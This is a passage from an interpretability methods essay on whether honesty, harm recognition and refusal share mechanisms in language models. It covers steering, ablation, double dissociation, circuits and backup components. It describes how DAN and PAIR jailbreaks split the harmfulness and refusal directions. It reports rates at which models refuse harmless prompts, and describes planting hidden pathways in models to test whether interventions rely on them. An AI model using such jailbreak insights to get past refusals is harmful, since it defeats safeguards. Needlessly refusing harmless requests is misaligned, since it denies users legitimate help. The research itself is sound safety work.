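| 10, 19 | 38, 19 | The side effect reaches B by another path, perhaps because the vector is impure |
| 38, 4 | 38, 19 | The candidates carry the side effect, but steering can change A without them |
| 38, 19 | 38, 19 | Neither effect needs the candidates |
| 10, 4 | 12, 5 | Freezing almost any components blocks steering, so the result is not specific |

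Even the favourable result doesn't show that B itself uses the candidates, because A's components might only act on a later stage of B. The researcher should therefore steer towards B as well. If this raises B by 30 points normally and by 28 with the candidates fixed, B can change without them, and the evidence so far supports only a one-way coupling from A to B. If it raises B by only 8 points with the candidates fixed, steering towards B relies on the same components. Both vectors must be added before the first candidate, since a vector added later cannot act through it.

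The reverse test copies the candidates' steered values into an unsteered run. If two parallel paths can each produce the whole effect, freezing one leaves the effect unchanged, but copying its steered values reproduces the effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between replacements that test whether a component is necessary and those that test whether it is sufficient.

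A mediator can be a quantity such as the model's confidence, rather than a set of components. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studies why steering a model's confidence changes how often it abstains from answering. It distinguishes a shift of confidence towards the concrete answers from a change in the rule the model uses to decide, given its confidence, whether to abstain. This kind of analysis can explain what changes without identifying the heads or MLPs responsible.

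### Testing the components on ordinary prompts

Steering can act through components that the model hardly uses otherwise, so the researcher must also ablate the candidate components without steering, both on prompts that normally produce A and on prompts that normally produce B.

Suppose the model shows A on 80 per cent of its prompts and B on 70 per cent. The researcher replaces the candidate components' outputs with those from matched prompts that do not call for the behaviour. If A falls to 25 per cent and B to 30, while replacing the outputs of a random set of components leaves them at 77 and 68, both behaviours normally depend on the candidates. If only A falls, the side effect on B probably occurred through components that B does not normally depend on.

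The replacement value matters, because ablating the same component can be a much larger change for one behaviour than for the other. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every replacement on one scale. Let a be the component's activation on a prompt and a′ its activation on the counterpart prompt, with midpoint m = (a + a′)/2. Replacing a with v gives the dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

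The dose λ is 1 when the activation is unchanged, 0 when it is replaced with the midpoint of its values on the two prompts, and −1 when it is replaced with its value on the other prompt. Suppose a head has activations of 2 and −2 on a pair of prompts for honesty, but 6 and 2 on a pair for refusal. Setting the head to zero on the first prompt of each pair gives λ = 0 for honesty, which removes the signal, and λ = −2 for refusal, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. If refusal is then impaired more than honesty, the larger dose may be the cause. Using the value from the other prompt instead gives λ = −1 for both behaviours.

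### Harm recognition and refusal

Zhao and colleagues made the clearest attempt to separate two closely related behaviours by experiment. They noticed that removing the formatting tokens that normally follow the user's instruction made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests. The model has already processed the whole request by the last token of the instruction, so some computation relevant to refusal must often happen during the formatting tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

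To separate harmfulness from refusal, the team added harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They then tested whether each of these requests more closely resembled the harmful requests that the model refused or the harmless ones that it accepted.

| Position | Accepted harmful requests resemble | Refused harmless requests resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the instruction | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
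| Last token of the prompt | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

The activations group by harmfulness at the earlier position and by refusal at the later one. Zhao and colleagues also checked the neighbouring tokens, and only the last token of the instruction showed the harmfulness pattern in every model. They point out that the later grouping could also arise if the model accepts some harmful requests because it misclassifies them as harmless. Both positions might then represent harmfulness.

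Their reply-inversion task tests whether a direction raises perceived harm or merely promotes refusing words. Models normally refuse harmful requests and comply with harmless ones. In this task, the prompt asks whether the request could cause harm, so the right answer is "Certainly" for a harmful request and "No" for a harmless one. A direction that raises perceived harm should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", whereas one that merely promotes refusing words should push it towards "No".

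As described earlier, the harmfulness direction changed "No" to "Certainly" on harmless requests and the refusal direction generally did not. Zhao and colleagues also report in slides that, on harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", and adding the refusal direction also gave "No". The cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

These results are strong evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that refusal steering leaves the judgement of harm intact, because "No" is also a way to refuse. The steering could raise perceived harm slightly and still produce "No" by directly making that word more likely. When a reader asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", Zhao and colleagues replied that the model sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like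 "No". Labelling the answers A and B in random order would avoid most of this problem.

Jailbreaks also fit the one-way coupling from harm to refusal described earlier. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal inside Qwen2. It identified 75 per cent of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, identified 17.8 per cent. The model therefore often represented a request as harmful without refusing it.

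### Training the two directions together

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the cosine between these directions varies by layer and model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it peaks around layer 12 and falls in the late layers. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the model, then rises sharply at the end.

In Llama's late layers, DAN jailbreak prompts, which ask the model to adopt a persona, activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. PAIR jailbreak prompts, which reword the request, did the reverse. So activating one direction at that depth does not automatically activate the other.

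Chua and colleagues then trained both models to activate the two directions together. For a harmful prompt, part of the loss was

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

where p_harm is the cosine between the activation and the harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, and p_ref is the cosine with the refusal direction after it. On harmless prompts, the loss penalised positive values of either. They applied similar terms to the model's replies, trained it on refusals of harmful requests, and penalised changes to its answers on harmless ones.

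The cosine between the two directions rose in the trained layers and stayed higher in later ones, but changed little in earlier layers. To separate the effect of the coupling terms from that of ordinary refusal training, the team also trained models without the coupling terms. In the table, the harm score is a judge's rating from 0 to 1, averaged over three kinds of jailbreak. Over-refusal is the share of harmless test prompts that the model refused.

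| Training | Llama: harm score | Llama: over-refusal | Qwen: harm score | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 11% | 0.63 | 9% |
| Without coupling terms | 0.23 | 7% | 0.40 | 10% |
| With coupling terms | 0.12 | 4% | 0.17 | 3% |

The coupling terms clearly helped, but this doesn't establish that they created a causal link between recognising harm and refusing. The loss is a sum, so training can strengthen each signal separately, which could explain the improvement. One could test for a link by steering along the harmfulness direction before and after training and comparing how much refusals rise. The gains were smallest on CodeAttack, where Llama's harm score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. This attack disguises requests as programming tasks and left both directions almost inactive at the end of the prompt.

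### Double dissociation

In a dissociation, an intervention changes one behaviour and leaves another intact. A single dissociation can occur just because one behaviour is more fragile. If complex refusals need 90 per cent of a component's capacity and simple factual answers need 40 per cent, mild damage harms only the refusals, even though both behaviours use the component.

Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, one lesion must impair the first function but not the second, while another must impair the second but not the first. In the standard example, damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. A difference in fragility between the two functions can't explain this pattern, because the more fragile one should suffer more from both lesions.

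*Measuring unconscious cognition* gives the formal version. If two measures both rise with the same underlying quantity, no change in that quantity can move them in opposite directions. But the argument requires both measures to rise with it. Dunn and Kirsner asked what follows if a researcher does not know this, and a language model shows why the question matters. Suppose a single variable for caution controls both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones:

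| Intervention (invented figures) | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| Lower caution | 40% | 95% |
| Raise caution | 95% | 40% |

A single variable, caution, produces this textbook double dissociation by helping with one task and hurting the other. Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a "reversed association", in which the two measures move together under some conditions and in opposite directions under others. An intervention that lowered both rates to 50 per cent would complete the pattern here, and no single variable with a consistent effect on each measure could explain all four rows. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* objects that a reversed association is just an ordinary double dissociation that works even when the direction of the measures is unknown. That seems right for psychological tests with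 an obvious direction, but the direction of a side effect in a language model is often unclear.

A network can also produce crossed deficits without separate modules if its units carry several variables at once. Plaut and Shallice showed this in 1993 by damaging small artificial networks to different degrees, as *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) recounts. *Systemic neuropsychology* makes the same point about patients and adds that compensation after an injury can contribute to crossed deficits.

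*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in language models. It looked for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model answer like a person with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. In most cases, the two sets shared more heads than random sets of the same sizes would. Ties in the ranking of heads inflate the overlap somewhat, but the result still illustrates that different deficits can come from damage to many of the same components.

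A double dissociation shows that each behaviour can be changed without affecting the other, but the two may still share components. If behaviour A depends on heads 1 and 2 and behaviour B depends on heads 2 and 3, ablating heads 1 and 3 separately gives a perfect double dissociation, and only ablating head 2 reveals the shared component.

### Steering towards both behaviours at once

Suppose vectors for honesty and caution each make a model refuse more often. If both act through a shared component whose effect is limited, one might expect applying them together to increase refusals by less than the sum of their separate effects, and by exactly that sum if they act separately.

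This test is misleading when effects are measured in percentages. Suppose the model refuses half the time and each vector adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal (2 logits). Either vector alone raises the refusal rate to 88 per cent, and both together raise it to 98. Adding the two separate gains of 38 points to the original 50 would give 126 per cent, which is impossible. If the model instead starts at about 2 per cent, each vector alone raises the rate to 12 per cent and both together raise it to 50, so the joint gain is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. The vectors seem to interfere with each other in the first case and reinforce each other in the second, but their effects on the log-odds add exactly in both.

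It is better to compute the interaction from the log-odds ℓ:

I = ℓ(both) − ℓ(honesty) − ℓ(caution) + ℓ(neither)

Here I is 0 from either starting point. This does not show that the mechanisms are separate, because the effects of two vectors acting through one component also add exactly if the component responds linearly. A non-zero value does not show that the mechanisms share a component either, because transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer, so adding one vector can weaken the effect of another even if different heads read them.

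An interaction is harder to dismiss when a vector's effect changes sign. If the honesty vector raises refusals on its own but lowers them when the caution vector is present, no order-preserving rescaling of the outcome can remove the interaction. The sign change doesn't show where in the model the interaction occurs, but the researcher can investigate this by measuring a candidate component's output with neither vector, each vector alone, and both together. If each vector alone brings the output close to its maximum and the two together add little more, they probably compete for that component.

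### Training one behaviour and testing another

Developers mostly change behaviour by training, so a researcher may want to know whether training for behaviour A also changes behaviour B. The training prompts should give B no opportunity to appear, and the test of B should use unrelated prompts in a different format. A control model needs the same amount of training on neutral examples. If honesty training raises refusals of harmful requests from 60 to 72 per cent and neutral training raises them only to 61, then honesty training changes refusal.

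Whether training one behaviour transfers to another also depends on the rest of the training objective. When Chua and colleagues trained models only on a mixture of ordinary replies and refusals of harmful requests, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 11 to 24 per cent in Llama and from 9 to 34 per cent in Qwen. When they added a penalty for changing the models' predictions on harmless prompts, the rates were 7 per cent in Llama and 10 per cent in Qwen.

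A lack of transfer is also ambiguous, because training may change only the last steps of a behaviour. Zhao and colleagues report that training models to accept harmful instructions had minimal effect on their internal judgement of harm. This is expected if refusal depends on the judgement but the judgement does not depend on refusal, so the result does not show that refusal never depended on the judgement.

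Transfer alone doesn't locate a mechanism, because training changes many components at once. It may alter a shared component, change the general tone of the model's replies or create a new link between the behaviours. Zhao and colleagues suggest, for example, that the effects of harmful fine-tuning in one area may spread to others because refusal directions are similar across kinds of risk, while harmfulness directions are more specific, but they leave this for future work.

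A researcher could trace the transfer by running the original and trained models on the same text and copying the candidates' outputs from the original model into the trained one. If this returns B to its original level and copying the outputs of a random set does not, the transfer passes through the candidates. Ablating the candidates in the original model on ordinary prompts would then show whether both behaviours depended on them before training.

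### If the circuit is not unique

All these tests start from a set of candidate components, and several different sets may explain a behaviour equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined a network small enough to test every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had hundreds of possible interpretations on average. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

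In the experiments, larger networks had more explanations, while networks trained on several logic functions had fewer, at least up to four functions. Language models are very large and trained on many tasks, so it is hard to predict from these results how severe the problem is for them.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested five language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on continuing a repeated sequence, such as A B C D … A B C, with D. They extracted 75 circuits, using groups of words that differed in frequency and repeating each search three times. The circuits for rare and common words differed in structure, but connections found with only one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections common to most word groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

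Their tests could detect real differences. The team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, then used ablation to confirm that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those six models, the tests showed that the circuits differed in both structure and function.

A small overlap between the circuits for two behaviours is therefore weak evidence that their mechanisms are separate. It should be compared with the overlap between circuits found in repeated searches for the same behaviour. If two honesty circuits typically share 60 per cent of their connections and an honesty circuit shares 55 per cent with a refusal circuit, the honesty and refusal circuits overlap almost as much as two honesty circuits do. The searches should also vary the wording, because *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*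 (2026) found that prompts with different templates tend to activate different circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) suggests reporting a probability distribution over circuits instead of a single circuit. Exchanging circuits between behaviours, as Cheng and colleagues did between refusal vectors, tests function more directly than counting shared connections.

Such exchanges should keep only the connections that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so keeping them all can make almost any circuit seem to work for both behaviours.

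Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is to predict or control a model. This applies to a positive mediation result, because blocking one set of components can remove both effects even if blocking other sets would also remove them. A claim that two behaviours share no mechanism is much harder to defend, because it must also hold for every circuit the search missed.

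### Backup components

Language models can have backup components, which can mask the effect of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer increased the effect of another. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers had backup, but it was imperfect, so ablating them still changed the output noticeably. If a component serves both honesty and refusal but only honesty has a backup, ablating the component will look like a dissociation.

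Ahmad and colleagues argue that these backups do not switch on when a component fails. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect, and many later neurons pushed against them even when nothing was ablated. As the team weakened the main signal, this opposition shrank and eventually became support. Between doses of 1 and −1, each later neuron's contribution was approximately

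E(λ) = b + γλ

where b is its baseline and γ is its response to the main signal. Of 81 later neurons and directions tested, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. The team had selected them for writing words related to truth or falsity, so the proportion may be different elsewhere in the models. The straight line also held at intermediate doses that the team had not used to fit it. A component that only starts to work after a failure should instead have stayed flat up to some threshold.

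A researcher can hold the later compensating components at their normal values during the ablation, so that compensation doesn't hide a dependence. Comparing the result with an ordinary ablation separates what the candidate normally contributes from what the model can do without it. Ablating components together also helps. In models with two main neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that disturbing both at a low dose changed the later neurons by more than the sum of the changes from disturbing each alone, because each neuron carries some of the signal when the other is disturbed.

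### Unnatural activations

Holding components fixed combines activations from two runs, and the combination may never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that natural activations lie within a distance r of their average, and that two of them lie at (r, 0) and (0, r) relative to it. Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is √2 × r from the average, so outside the natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can activate a pathway that the model never normally uses.

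Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can recognise the harmful cases. In four language models, they planted pathways designed to stay inactive on all normal test prompts. They then checked which interventions gave the expected answer only because of a planted pathway.

The distance between an altered activation and the nearest natural ones did not help identify interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", these interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. A better method is to restrict later neurons to the range they have on natural prompts with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. This worked well when individual neurons left their natural range, but was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unnatural.

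Interventions found by optimisation were especially prone to the problem. When Liu and Chen trained a search for the relevant direction with detectable planted pathways present, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. Without planted pathways, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on neurons outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 per cent did so for one search that the researchers had deliberately kept away from the genuine direction. Replacements taken from closely matched prompts are probably safer than optimised vectors, but the low figures do not cover unnatural combinations of neuron activity.

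### Components that every behaviour uses

Any two behaviours share some components, because every reply uses the embedding, the unembedding and many heads that handle grammar. Ablating a candidate set that includes enough of these will damage honesty and refusal along with everything else. Ablating a random set does not fully control for this, since it may contain fewer of the general components.

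The researcher should therefore repeat both the mediation and the ablation on several unrelated behaviours. If steering towards formality raises formality by 30 points normally and by 28 with the candidates fixed, the candidates are fairly specific to A and B. If the effect instead falls to 7 points, the candidates carry steering effects in general, and the results for A and B are no evidence of a special link. The comparison should include behaviours of similar difficulty and style, such as explaining a recipe politely, because a model may still answer simple arithmetic questions after damage that would disrupt any long reply.

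Two behaviours that both depend on a very general component still share it, and a developer who edits it may change both. The more interesting claim is that the two behaviours overlap more in the components they depend on than either does with unrelated behaviours. Only a comparison with unrelated behaviours can support that claim.

### Ranking the evidence

The table lists evidence for a shared mechanism from strongest to weakest. This ranking applies to experiments that use the relevant controls, such as crossed prompt sets for cosines and matched length for side effects.

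| Evidence | What a researcher can claim |
|---|---|
| Holding the same components fixed blocks steering towards A and towards B, and ablating them on ordinary prompts impairs both but spares unrelated behaviours | A and B share a mechanism that includes these components |
| Ablation on ordinary prompts impairs both but spares unrelated behaviours | Both normally depend on these components, though perhaps for different information |
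| Holding components fixed blocks the effects of steering A on both A and B | This side effect passes through these components under steering |
| Circuits for A and B are interchangeable | The same later components can carry both steering effects |
| Training for A changes B on unrelated prompts | This training couples the behaviours somewhere in the model |
| Steering towards A changes B | This vector affects processing that B depends on |
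| A and B activate the same latents | Both sets of prompts contain something that these latents detect |
| The directions for A and B have a high cosine | The average differences overlap at this layer |
| A and B have similar outputs or the same label | Nothing about the mechanism |
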